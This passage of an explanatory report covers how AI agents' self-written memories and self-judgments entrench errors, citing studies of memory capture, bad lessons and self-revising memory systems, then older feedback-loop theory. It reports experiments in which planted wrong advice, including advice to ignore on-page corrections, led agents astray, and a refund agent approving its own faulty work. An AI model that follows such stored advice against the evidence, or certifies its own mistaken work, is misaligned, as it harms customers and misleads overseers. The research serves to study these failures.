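| One attempt, after which the same model wrote lessons | 22% |
| One attempt, with lessons based on the model's own verdict of success or failure | 16% |
| Four attempts by one model, compared with each other | 11% |
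| Separate executors, third-party distiller and unanimous review | 5% |

The researchers chose tasks on which at least one attempt had failed, so these shares don't estimate how common traps are in ordinary memories. They also didn't report how many lessons each method produced, so the uncertainty in the shares is unknown, and a method with a lower share could have stored more bad lessons in total.

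Review discards some correct lessons along with the wrong ones. In one pool of candidate lessons, 80% were correct. For every 1,000 candidates, unanimous review kept 656 of the 800 correct lessons and 24 of the 200 wrong ones. This raised the share of correct lessons to 96.5%, but it discarded 144 correct lessons while removing 176 wrong ones.

The second reviewer screened out about as many wrong lessons as an independent one would. Separately, the two reviewers approved 40% and 32% of the wrong lessons. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both approve 12.8% of them (0.40 × 0.32), and the actual figure was 12%. Kohli's nine judges, by contrast, were equivalent to only about two independent votes. The two reviewers had written rules and tool responses to check against, which may have made their mistakes less alike. But without knowing the number of candidates, we can't rule out luck.

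Agents with the reviewed memory did better on tasks that had not been used to build it. Across simulated airline, retail and telecom service, a model completed 76.4% of these tasks without memory, 76.5% with lessons from direct self-reflection, and 85.1% with reviewed lessons. Review accounts for only part of this gain. On retail tasks that the memory already covered, success was 82.9% with direct self-reflection, 87.1% with several attempts and a separate distiller, and 88.6% once the researchers also added review.

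Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a bad lesson changes what an agent does. They selected new retail tasks for which the software retrieved a confirmed trap, and ran the same model 60 times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Bad lesson left in place | 50% | 40% |
| Bad lesson removed | 30% | 55% |
| Bad lesson corrected | 20% | 65% |

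The other retrieved entries stayed the same, so the difference comes from the one lesson. The 30% that remained after its removal suggests that the model often makes this error unprompted, which may be how the lesson arose. Deleting a bad lesson removes only the memory's contribution, while a correction also counters the model's own tendency to make the error. The 60 runs covered an unreported number of distinct tasks. All were selected because a trap had turned up, so the effect is probably smaller across ordinary tasks.

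### How an error can outlive its lesson

As noted earlier, deleting a lesson leaves behind whatever the agent did under its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls the resulting process error reproduction. In the shop, it could run as follows:

1. The agent stores a rule that it should refund late faults in full.
2. The software retrieves the rule when the toaster customer writes, and the agent pays the refund.
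3. The record of the toaster case enters the memory.
4. The agent later draws lessons from a batch of records that includes the toaster, and writes a new rule that faulty appliances qualify for a refund at any time.
5. An auditor finds the first rule and deletes it, but the toaster record and the new rule remain.

In step 4, the agent doesn't need to see the first rule, because the rule's effect is already in the record. An auditor who searches for the first rule's wording may miss the new rule.

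The paper breaks one round of this process into three probabilities. Let *q* be the probability that a batch of records includes one produced under a bad rule, α the probability that such a batch yields another bad rule, and η the probability that the system then stores it. The probability that a batch adds a bad descendant in this way is

*q* × α × η

With *q* = 0.4, α = 0.3 and η = 0.5, the formula gives 6%. Operators can stop the process by excluding the affected records, which makes *q* zero, or by rejecting every bad rule, which makes η zero. The formula covers a single round and doesn't imply that errors multiply.

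The evidence that stored errors spread to new lessons is indirect. The researchers logged which stored lessons an agent had in its context when it produced each record, so they could trace new lessons back to earlier ones. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower in episodes where the agent retrieved it than in episodes where it did not. In most of six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points.

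Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without inheritance. If one type of task is hard, agents will fail more often when they retrieve lessons about it, and both the old and new lessons will get flags. The paper does not report how many lessons were in each group, and it presents the result only as an association.

A more controlled test gave an agent 30 tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. The agent completed 23% of them with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. It completed only about one fewer task with incorrect lessons than with none, so the test shows a much clearer benefit from good lessons than harm from bad ones. The test also ended before the agent could write new lessons.

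### Throwing the lessons away

The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps records and outcomes but no lessons. Before each task, the agent retrieves similar records and either reads them directly or has a model write temporary guidance from them, such as a plan based on successes or a list of warnings based on failures. A selection rule favours the option that has worked best on similar tasks, with a small penalty for options that require writing guidance. When the task ends, the system discards the guidance and stores the new record.

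The tests used three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments. Each system worked through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted tasks it hadn't seen. The average success rate was 59.9% with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored lessons alone and 49.3% with both. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average, partly because some tasks took fewer steps.

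In an experiment that varied only whether the system kept its guidance, discarding the guidance helped in all four settings tested. The weaker model, Llama-4-Scout, completed 54.7% of household tasks when the system discarded guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

Anti-Persistence scored highest in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The two exceptions involved Gemma-4-31B, the model that performed best without memory. On household tasks, it scored 97.3% with Anti-Persistence and 98.0% with Reflexion, an older method that stores written reflections on failures. On science tasks, it scored 54.1% with Anti-Persistence and 56.3% with a method that stores both records and lessons. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

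Filtering lessons before storage gave mixed results. When GPT-5.5 assessed each new lesson, success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% with a memory made only of lessons. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence cut its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. So advice can do harm even when a strong model has approved it, perhaps because it no longer fits the current task.

These comparisons support storing fewer lessons, but they do not show that error reproduction is the reason. A stored lesson can also cause harm directly each time the software retrieves it, or distract the agent from better evidence. None of the experiments tests whether the same error comes back after a bad lesson is deleted.

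In the benchmarks, the system also received feedback on whether each task had succeeded. In the shop, where the memory records wrongly approved refunds as successes, discarding the guidance would not help, because the agent could derive the same bad advice again from that record.

### A store that only grows

Some memories never delete anything, so it is possible to work out how far an error can spread in them. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a store that starts with ten records about an invented company. Some give the correct value for a figure such as its revenue, and the rest give a value with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picks eight records at random, the model answers a question about the figure, and its answer becomes a new record.

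No judge screens the entries, so all of them enter the store. The model also can't know the correct value from training, so it depends entirely on what the software retrieves.

The copy function γ(φ) describes the model's behaviour in this loop. It is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the retrieved records are false. Suppose the store has *n* records and a false share *f*, and the model's overall probability of writing a false record from such a store is *g*. The expected change in the false share after one more record is

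(*g* − *f*) / (*n* + 1)

The false share therefore tends to rise when the model adds false records at a higher rate than the store already contains them.

This gives a simple threshold for a mostly correct store. If the software retrieves *k* records and *f* is small, the chance that one of them is false is about *kf*. The model then writes a false record with a probability of about *kf* × γ(1/*k*), provided it makes no errors of its own when all the records are correct. This exceeds *f* only if

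γ(1/*k*) > 1/*k*

With eight retrieved records, an error tends to spread if the model copies a lone false record more than one time in eight. In a repeat of the experiment with the capitals of 36 real places, this threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

The threshold is a poor predictor of what happens to a store that is already mostly false. When nine in ten records were false at the start, four of the five models had an expected drift towards the truth, but most of their runs still ended with more false records than true ones. The expected drift is an average, so it doesn't show the effect of chance in the first few steps, when one record can change the mix considerably.

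### Capture and recovery

A memory store is captured when false records have come to dominate it. Chen and colleagues ran five models (8 to 27 billion parameters) 44 times each, starting with nine out of ten records false. Of the 220 runs, 173 (79%) ended in capture, 39 recovered to a false share of about 31% or less, and the other eight ended in between. Capture rates ranged from 68% for Gemma-3-27B to 100% for Qwen3-8B.

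Runs end near the extremes because copying reinforces itself. Each false record makes later retrievals more likely to contain falsehoods, and the more falsehoods the model sees, the more likely it is to repeat one. To check this, the researchers replaced the model with a biased coin that gave a false answer 30% of the time, whatever the store contained. With the coin, 113 of 300 runs ended with between 35% and 50% of the store false.

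Two runs of Gemma-3-27B diverged from the first answer. In both, the model first saw eight records, seven of them false. In one run it answered correctly at first and in 148 of 150 answers overall, and the store ended 7% false. In the other it began with the false value and never gave the correct one, and the store ended 99% false. The runs used different invented facts, which may have influenced the first answer. In twelve of an initial fifteen runs, the direction after two steps matched the final outcome.

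The researchers cannot fully explain this early split. They expected chance to matter less in larger stores, but starting with 80 records instead of 10 hardly reduced the variation between runs.

Using a larger model didn't prevent capture either. The researchers had predicted that stronger models would end in capture in less than half of their runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in all 20. The model didn't necessarily reason badly, because if seven records agree on a figure and one disagrees, a reader with no other source has good reason to believe the seven.

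Models are less likely to repeat a stored falsehood when they know the subject from outside the memory store. In the experiment with real capitals, when every retrieved record was false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the places they knew least about and 41% for those they knew best. The refund agent probably has no outside knowledge of this shop's return policy, so its case is closer to that of the invented company.

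A store can end in capture even when only a few of its records start out false. In runs with one model, the capture rate was 50% when one of the ten records was false at the start, 70% with three, 75% with five and 68% with nine. A single false record often reaches the model in a store this small, because a random choice of eight records out of ten includes any given record 80% of the time.

The copy function alone predicts much of this. When the researchers measured it on half of the invented facts and simulated the loop without a language model, the predicted capture rates for the other half were off by seven to eight percentage points on average. When they measured it on only three facts, the predictions were off by 28 points. To forecast how a real memory will behave, an operator would therefore need to measure copying on many topics.

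### Why the timing of grounding matters

A store that never deletes records keeps its correct ones. If it starts with ten records, nine of them false, and the model adds 150 more false ones, the false share reaches 159/160, or 99.4%. Several runs ended at exactly this share. The one correct record remains, but a random sample of eight of the 160 records includes it only 5% of the time.

Grounding, meaning information from outside the loop, lowers this ceiling. If *W* is the number of records the model writes and *R* the number of verified records that somebody adds, a store that starts with nine false records out of ten can reach a false share of at most

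(9 + *W*) / (10 + *W* + *R*)

With *W* = 150 and *R* = 20, the ceiling is 159/180, or 88%, so a modest number of verified records doesn't rule out capture. They help mainly by changing what the model reads, and therefore what it writes next. The experiments used other values of *R*, including 5, 15 and 45.

Verified records lower the false share much more when they are added early. Adding fifteen to the original ten records cuts the false share from 9/10 to 9/25, or 36%. If the store already has 145 records, adding fifteen cuts the false share only to 145/160 of its previous value, or about 91%.

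Chen and colleagues tested three schedules for adding verified records, with fifteen runs each. With fifteen verified records, the capture rate was 20% when they all came at the start, 33% when they were spread evenly and 40% when they came at the end, compared with 47% without any. With 45 verified records, the rate was 7% for the early schedule and 47% for the late one, the same as without any. The early schedule kept its advantage when they repeated the comparison with 220 runs per schedule.

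The exact rates from the small experiment are unreliable, since the same ungrounded setup gave 47% in fifteen runs and 79% in 220. The comparison is also somewhat biased against late grounding, because the experiment ended before the model could write anything influenced by it. Still, based on the arithmetic, checking the first few entries on a new topic appears better than auditing the same number a year later.

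One experiment added a consistency gate, a safeguard that admitted new records according to how well they agreed with the majority. The gate helped or made no difference in mostly correct stores. In mostly false stores, it rejected the corrections and admitted the falsehoods, and every model's store ended about 99% false. The same could happen to a shop that screens new lessons against its existing ones, because the check depends on most of the existing lessons being correct. Other admission systems weigh several signals besides agreement, and the experiment doesn't show how those would behave.

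Labeling records by source helped only when the label correlated with whether the record was true. Labeling an entry as written by the agent doesn't separate the agent's accurate entries from its inaccurate ones.

### The choice of records to retrieve

Most real systems rank records by similarity to the current question and retrieve the top few. When Chen and colleagues switched from random retrieval to this method, the capture rate fell from 53% to 3% for stores that began with one false record in ten, but rose from 93% to 100% for stores that began with nine in ten.

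The ranking kept returning the same eight records, so the model saw the same evidence at every step and tended to repeat its answer. Random retrieval occasionally returns enough minority records that they could change the answer, which helps false records in a mostly correct memory and true records in a mostly false one. The capture rates under random retrieval therefore probably overstate the danger to a mostly correct memory and understate how hard a mostly false one is to correct.

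The researchers first attributed the effect to the steadier evidence, then tested this by fixing some of the eight places and filling the rest at random. With zero, two, four, six and eight places fixed, the capture rates were 45%, 35%, 15%, 20% and 0%. The rate generally fell as more places were fixed, which fits their explanation, but the rise from four to six meant the explanation failed the test they had set in advance. That rise is a difference of one run out of twenty, and the researchers acknowledge that their test was too strict for such noisy data. They still treat the result as a lack of support for their explanation, but not as evidence for another one.

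Better ranking alone would not solve the problem. A question about the length of the return period matches a record that counts the period from purchase as closely as one that counts it from delivery. Three ranking methods, including simple word matching, could not separate the true value from the false one, because the two values were different answers to the same question.

### Agents that follow memory against the evidence

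In the invented-company experiment, the model had only the store to rely on, but an agent at work can often see that a memory doesn't fit its task. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested whether agents then ignore the memory. They gave web-browsing agents advice that was plausible but wrong for the task, and compared each run with one that started from the same state without memory.

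On 77 tasks that had proved sensitive to memory, five models followed wrong advice from memory at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. Runs that followed it succeeded 17% to 31% of the time, compared with 23% to 49% on the same tasks without memory. Among runs of two Qwen models that left the path they would have taken without memory, 27% to 42% returned to it when the advice was helpful, but only 7% to 15% did when it was wrong. After a wrong step, an agent sees different pages, which may make the original path harder to find.

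Because the researchers selected these tasks for their sensitivity to memory, they also built 231 new ones with known traps. The results were worse for stronger models, mainly because those models had more to lose:

| Model | Success without memory | Success with wrong advice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 32.9% | 6.9% |

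Memories from unrelated tasks on the same site changed success by less than three points, so the harm came from the content of the advice, not the extra text. In one group of tasks, the memory contained advice to ignore an explicit correction on the page. Success on those tasks fell by 4 to 25 points, so feedback from the environment doesn't reliably override a stored error.

The researchers wrote or commissioned the wrong advice and placed it in the agent's context, so the rates don't measure how often an agent's own memory misleads it. But they show why a bad entry can matter even if the agent has evidence against it.

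Telling the agent to verify a memory before acting on it reduced the damage for Qwen3.5-27B by 17 points, but it also reduced the benefit of good memories by 11 points. A more selective policy was to attempt each task without memory and retry with helpful memory only after a failure. With this policy, the same model succeeded on 50.6% of the original 77 tasks, compared with 41.6% when it always used the memory. The policy depends on knowing that the first attempt failed. If the refund agent's own judge made that decision, the agent would not receive the memory when the judge had wrongly approved its work.

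### When the memory system revises itself

Some systems also let an agent change how the memory works, for example by rewriting the prompts that extract and retrieve information. The agent tests the current version on a set of questions, diagnoses the failures and proposes a revision. The revision becomes the basis for the next round only if the memory system as a whole scores higher.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, examined four such methods on questions about long conversations. When they repeatedly tested an unchanged version, about 2% to 11% of the answers switched between right and wrong, mostly because the model worded its answers differently each time. Depending on the method, 50% to 96% of the accepted steps changed the score by no more than this noise could explain.

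Such a step may still be a real improvement, but a loop can't establish that by testing each version only once. The failures it tries to repair are also unreliable signs of a fault. With one method, MemPro, 31% of the initial failures on one benchmark disappeared when the researchers ran the question again, and another 34% remained even when the model received the correct evidence. The researchers could trace only about a third to a fault in extraction, retrieval or answering.

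A single score also hides damage. If a revision fixes nine answers out of 100 and breaks five others, the score rises by four points, and the loop records only that rise. Revisions often break answers because a new prompt applies to every question, including those the old prompt handled well. Over successive rounds, revisions fixed fewer answers but continued to break others, and in nearly all settings late revisions broke at least as many answers as they fixed.

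Gains on the questions the loop used for selection did not always carry over to new ones. Over four complete runs, MemPro improved by an average of 16.2 points on the selection questions and 3.8 points on new ones. For GEPA, which revises only prompts, the figures were 5.7 and 0.2. EvolveMem, which adjusts a retrieval system's settings, gained 8.2 and 9.5 points, so this loss is not inevitable.

Fang and colleagues then changed MemPro to test versions more than once, narrow any revision that broke other answers, and accept a revision only if its lasting fixes outnumbered the answers it broke. Accuracy on new questions rose by about three to five points and varied much less between runs. These benchmarks came with known answers, so the scores' main flaw was noise. If the shop's own model supplied the scores, repeated testing would average out the noise but leave any error the model makes every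 time.

Clearing a system's memory and rebuilding it to remove one error will probably change some unrelated answers too. When the researchers rebuilt EvolveMem's memory from the same conversations with unchanged code, 17% of the outcomes changed, about five times as many as when the system answered twice from the same memory.

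## Earlier analyses of feedback loops

Long before language models had memory, sociologists and economists described feedback loops that keep mistakes from being corrected. Their models are much simpler than an AI agent, so it is easier to see which part of a loop makes an error persist.

### Predictions that make themselves true

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a fictional bank in 1932 that is sound when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, the queues alarm other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The depositors complete the feedback loop, because the rumour could harm the bank only through their withdrawals.

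Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, were unemployed after the First World War, and many took work from employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists could then cite real cases of strikebreaking. Merton argues that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, noting that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers.

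The unionists' observations were accurate, but they misidentified the cause. Merton calls the result a "reign of error", because the person who made the prediction can cite the outcome as proof.

This theory applies only where the outcome responds to the prediction. Merton's counterexample is Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict. Likewise, many of an AI system's verdicts on its own work do not affect whether the work is correct. Approving a late refund, for example, does not make it comply with the policy. But if the agent predicts that a customer will be difficult and therefore writes curtly, the customer may well complain, and the complaint supports the prediction.

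### Beliefs that meet no contrary evidence

A false belief can also last without coming true if it keeps people from doing the thing that would disprove it. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define this situation for games. Each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they can be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. The wrong beliefs can persist because the players' own choices determine what evidence they see.

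Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that if a false belief leads a government to adopt a bad policy, the results will eventually expose the mistake, but if it keeps the government from adopting a good policy, there are no results to learn from.

In the main example, an international agency advises two countries on whether to grant a foreign investor a monopoly. The investor has two units of money and normally puts one in each country. Each unit produces a total benefit of 3 under a monopoly and 4 under competition. In one year out of ten, one of the countries refuses to grant the monopoly, and the investor puts both units in the other. The agency therefore observes a benefit of zero without a monopoly and an average of 3.3 with one (3 in nine years and 6 in the tenth), so it recommends monopolies everywhere. But if both countries refused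 at once, the investor would have no monopoly to move to and would keep one unit in each country, so each would get 4.

The agency's figures are all correct. A cautious trial would not help either, because abolishing the monopoly in one country produces the zero the agency expects. Even if each country refused independently in 10% of years, both would refuse in only 1%, so evidence against the belief would accumulate slowly.

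A loop can therefore be stable even when the judge is unbiased, because an independent judge can correct only mistakes about actions the agent takes. Suppose the refund agent always refunds broken kettles because it expects that a repair would satisfy only half of the customers. An independent auditor surveys customers after each refund and finds that 80% are satisfied, as the agent expected. If repairs would satisfy 90%, surveys about refunds will never reveal it.

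A release gate's wrongful rejections are harder to discover than its wrongful approvals. A bad version that passes goes into use, where it can fail visibly, but rejecting a good version leaves no record of how well it would have worked. Similarly, an agent in the robot experiment declined fifteen times to make a change because the memory listed an untried request as a failure.

Players escape such an equilibrium only by experimenting enough with actions they believe to be worse. Laboratory games suggest that people often experiment too little. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. According to Fudenberg and Levine, responders knowingly gave up money by rejecting offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much because they didn't know which other offers would succeed. The theory is less convincing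 where small experiments are cheap and informative, as when a firm constantly adjusts its prices. The shop is more like the firm, since it could offer a repair in one case out of twenty and compare the results.

### Patrols and urns

The false belief about repairs persists but does not grow. In predictive policing, a feedback loop can turn a small difference into a large one. The software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, and the officers add new records wherever they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this with an urn of coloured balls:

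1. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in area A, and each black ball for one in area B.
2. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, go to the area it stands for, and return the ball to the urn.
3. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols in each settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. The two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and with those starting counts, the first area would almost always end up with close to its initial 62% of patrols, even if crime rates were equal. Further patrols would not reveal that the rates are equal in either case.

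If the rates differ at all, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. More patrols produce more records, which attract more patrols, and the higher rate gives one area a small advantage in every round. (Economists use similar urns to explain how a technology with an early lead can take over a market.)

The proof gives the final outcome but not how long it takes. Ignoring chance, if both areas start with equal counts, the count in the 10% area grows only as the 10/11 power of the count in the 11% area, so the larger count would have to multiply about 2,000-fold before it was twice the smaller one. With such a small difference, no police force would reach the total concentration that holds in the mathematical limit.

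The larger the difference between two areas' incident rates, the sooner it affects patrols. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing in every round. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols in proportion to these rates, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

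Residents also report crimes, and these reports can arrive from areas without patrols. If residents report at the true rates, the formula for the long-run split gives these results for the same two areas:

| Weight given to residents' reports | Share of patrols in the first area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 57% |

Even a small amount of outside information prevents total concentration, and an equal mix removes most of the error. The assumption about residents is optimistic, though, because reporting varies by neighbourhood and type of crime.

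The researchers' correction discounts the observations that the patrol schedule would lead anyone to expect. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the software discards 90% of the incidents that officers find there, and only 10% of those they find in B. Let *s* be A's share of patrols, and let λ be each area's crime rate. The chance of adding a record is then

for A: *s* × λ(A) × (1 − *s*)

for B: (1 − *s*) × λ(B) × *s*

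The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is the same for both areas, so new records accumulate in proportion to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to the data entering PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. In 300 simulated one-year runs, its predictions were still noisy but now varied around the correct split.

The refund shop could use the same idea to avoid mistaking how often a solution is used for how well it works. If the memory holds 900 successful refunds and 50 successful repairs, the shop should divide each number by how often the agent tried that solution. This correction works only if the agent still tries both, because *s*(1 − *s*) is zero once one option disappears. It also assumes that each record is true. In the model, every crime an officer finds is real, but the refund agent's recorded successes may be errors that its own judge approved,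 and dividing by frequency would not remove them.

### Refitting a model to its own effects

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues offer a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The loop closes when the bank trains its next model on the resulting data.

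Suppose the shop forecasts weekly kettle sales and gives kettles a better place on its website when the forecast is high. If θ is the forecast in hundreds, average sales are

1 + 0.5θ

Each week the shop replaces its forecast with the average sales that the previous forecast produced. The forecast starts at zero, rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and settles at 2. Average sales are then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the forecast looks perfectly calibrated. But the forecast causes half of the 200 sales, and comparing forecasts with sales would never show this.

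Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

More generally, if average sales are *a* + *c*θ, the stable forecast is *a*/(1 − *c*), and each round multiplies the distance to it by *c*. The forecasts therefore converge from any starting point only if *c* is between −1 and 1. With *c* = 1.2, they would grow until the number of customers limited sales. A negative *c* describes a self-defeating forecast, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted light traffic. If *c* is below −1, the forecasts swing more and more widely.

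For more complex models, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss is the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. In the kettle example with squared error, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2, so the condition holds (0.5 < 1). If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

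A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. In another example from the paper, a higher prediction makes an event more likely. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of the event, which then happens 75% of the time. A model that predicts 83% is less well calibrated, because the event then happens only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower because the outcomes are less uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way steering, as opposed to learning. A developer who selects models by their accuracy after release may therefore choose a model because it makes people more predictable.

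*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to separate a model's influence from the part of the outcome that does not depend on it. In the kettle example, the forecast rises by 1 in the first round and by 0.5 in the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives *c* = 0.5, and the sales that do not depend on the forecast are 100 a week. Two rounds are enough if *c* stays constant and the forecast is still changing. Once the forecast has settled at 2, there are no changes to compare, so the shop would have to alter it deliberately to estimate *c*.

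If some outside signal remains in a self-judging system's scores, the same calculation could measure how strongly one round's scores affect the next, but it would not show whether that signal is correct.

### Recommender systems

A video platform recommends what its model predicts people will watch, then trains the next model on what they watched. Prominent videos get more views, so a prediction that people will watch a video can make itself true. The range of videos people see can narrow because videos the platform never shows produce no evidence in their favour, and those it shows often collect more views. Users' tastes may also change in response.

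Hardt argues that retraining can still find the better videos. Suppose clicks depend 90% on a video's current ranking and 10% on its quality. If the platform rescales its scores to the same overall size after each round, they eventually line up with quality. Hardt measures the mismatch by the angle between the scores and the quality values. The tangent of half that angle shrinks by at least 10% per round, so it falls to a tenth of its initial value within 22 rounds.

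This result depends on conditions that a real platform may not meet. The platform has to keep showing every kind of video at least sometimes and gather enough data on each. Its influence also has to be equally strong for all of them. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and gains half a point for every point in its predicted score, while another has a quality of 1.2 and gains nothing. Without rescaling, their scores settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and 1.2, so the worse video ranks first permanently.

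Hardt's model and the urn model reach opposite conclusions partly because they assume different methods. The urn model counts incidents, so an area rises in the ranking just because officers visit it more. Hardt's model estimates the average outcome for each item, which does not depend on how often the platform shows it. Neither analysis measures how much a real recommender narrows what its users see. A platform could measure this by showing some users a more varied selection and comparing what they go on to watch with what other users watch.

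### Training on generated text

Language models that train on text from earlier models can lose quality or variety. This is called model collapse, and it can happen even if the outputs are never judged. Suppose one customer message in a thousand mentions a particular kettle fault, and each new model trains only on 1,000 messages generated by the previous one. The chance that none of those messages mentions the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no example of the fault, and no later model can recover it from generated messages alone.

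Keeping the original messages in the training data prevents this particular loss, because the rare example never disappears. Chen and colleagues, who studied capture in memory stores, cite earlier work showing that developers can avoid collapse by accumulating data instead of replacing it.

Hardt's 2026 paper adds exact rates for the ideal case of unlimited data. If a fraction λ of the training text comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the difference between the model and human text by λ. The difference gradually disappears if 10% of the text is fresh (λ = 0.9), and the model stays the same if none is (λ = 1). In this account, copying alone does not make a model worse, so collapse must have another cause, such as small samples. In self-rewarded training, by contrast, majority voting would amplify a common error even with unlimited data.

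The initial error still disappears if the share of fresh text shrinks over time, provided the share does not shrink too fast. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive rounds are enough to remove the error, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently.

Keeping all old data has a cost if the first model was already wrong, because its errors stay in the pool too. The following figures come from Hardt's formulas, assuming that the initial pool is as large as one round's new data:

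| Fresh human share of new data | Rounds to cut the initial error to a tenth, using only new data | Rounds if the developer keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | about 130 |
| 10% | 22 | about 15 billion |

A developer should therefore keep the original human text but not necessarily all the generated text.

Chen and colleagues point out that results about retraining do not transfer directly to an agent's memory. Training averages over a whole collection of text, while an agent reads a few records at a time, so chance affects the agent more. The theory of retraining also usually assumes that real data is available in every round, so it does not address when to add a limited number of verified records.

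### When the answer comes from the model itself

In most of these loops, the outside world responds, as when depositors withdraw money, officers find crimes or customers buy kettles. Chen and colleagues argue that the mathematics of such loops does not apply to an agent that reads its own records, because no environment responds to it. This seems too strong, since Hardt's equations cover a model that trains only on its own output. In the kettle formula, pure self-judging corresponds to *a* = 0 and *c* = 1, so each forecast reproduces the last one, and any forecast is stable however wrong it is.

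Kettle forecasts settle at 2 from any starting point because some sales do not depend on the forecast. Self-judging is worse in this respect, since the system has nothing comparable to pull it back. It also gets fewer warnings, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

But self-judging is often easier to interrupt, because the verdict does not change the facts being judged. To learn whether exclusion was causing strikebreaking, unions had to admit Black workers and wait. A bank can learn whether its rejected applicants would have repaid only by lending them money. The shop can compare a hundred stored refunds with its written policy in an afternoon, or run a copy of the agent with a different judge, without affecting any customers. In self-rewarded training, replacing the changing votes with fixed labels prevented the collapse.

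This advantage depends on having a standard to check against. The shop has a written policy, but a system that judges the depth of its own essays has no equivalent, so people would have to read the essays. The advantage also shrinks as the system's decisions affect people outside it. Once customers choose this shop because it accepts late returns, the refund rate depends partly on the agent's past verdicts, and the loop also runs through the outside world. An afternoon spent checking verdicts against the policy would still reveal the error, but the shop would not learn from it how customers will react when refunds for late returns stop.

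## How corrections become infeasible

To correct the error, the shop has to find it, stop the late refunds, and repair whatever relies on them. According to the forum post, this repair work grows with every decision the system approves for itself, until no correction is available. Testing this claim requires specifying exactly which corrections are available at a given time.

### The option space for correction

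The post offers no formula, so the one below is only an illustration. Let *k* be a possible correction, such as making the payment tool refuse any refund without an eligibility check. Its full cost at time *t* is

*C*(*k*, *t*) = *c*(*k*, *t*) + Σ *r*(*i*, *t*)

Here *c* is the cost of the change itself, and the sum adds the cost *r* of repairing each dependency *i* that the change would break. The correction is feasible at time *t* if the organisation can afford *C*, has time to finish the work, and has someone with the authority to order each step. The option space is the set of corrections that meet all three conditions.

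Suppose the shop can spend €20,000, and the costs develop like this:

| Correction | Cost after a week | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Check eligibility before all future refunds | €500 | €6,000 |
| Also clean the agent's memory | €1,000 | €18,000 |
| Also recover the refunds already paid | €2,000 | €150,000 |

After a week, the shop can still make any of these corrections. After a year, it can no longer recover the old refunds, but it can still stop making the error.

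The loss that remains after the best feasible correction is a better measure than the number of options left. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, and that the number available is always practically infinite. Counting them would be misleading, because what matters is whether any are good. In the example, the remaining loss is the money already paid, and it stops growing once the shop enforces the check. The option space has collapsed only if the best feasible correction achieves hardly more than doing nothing.

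### Impossible, unaffordable or unrecognised

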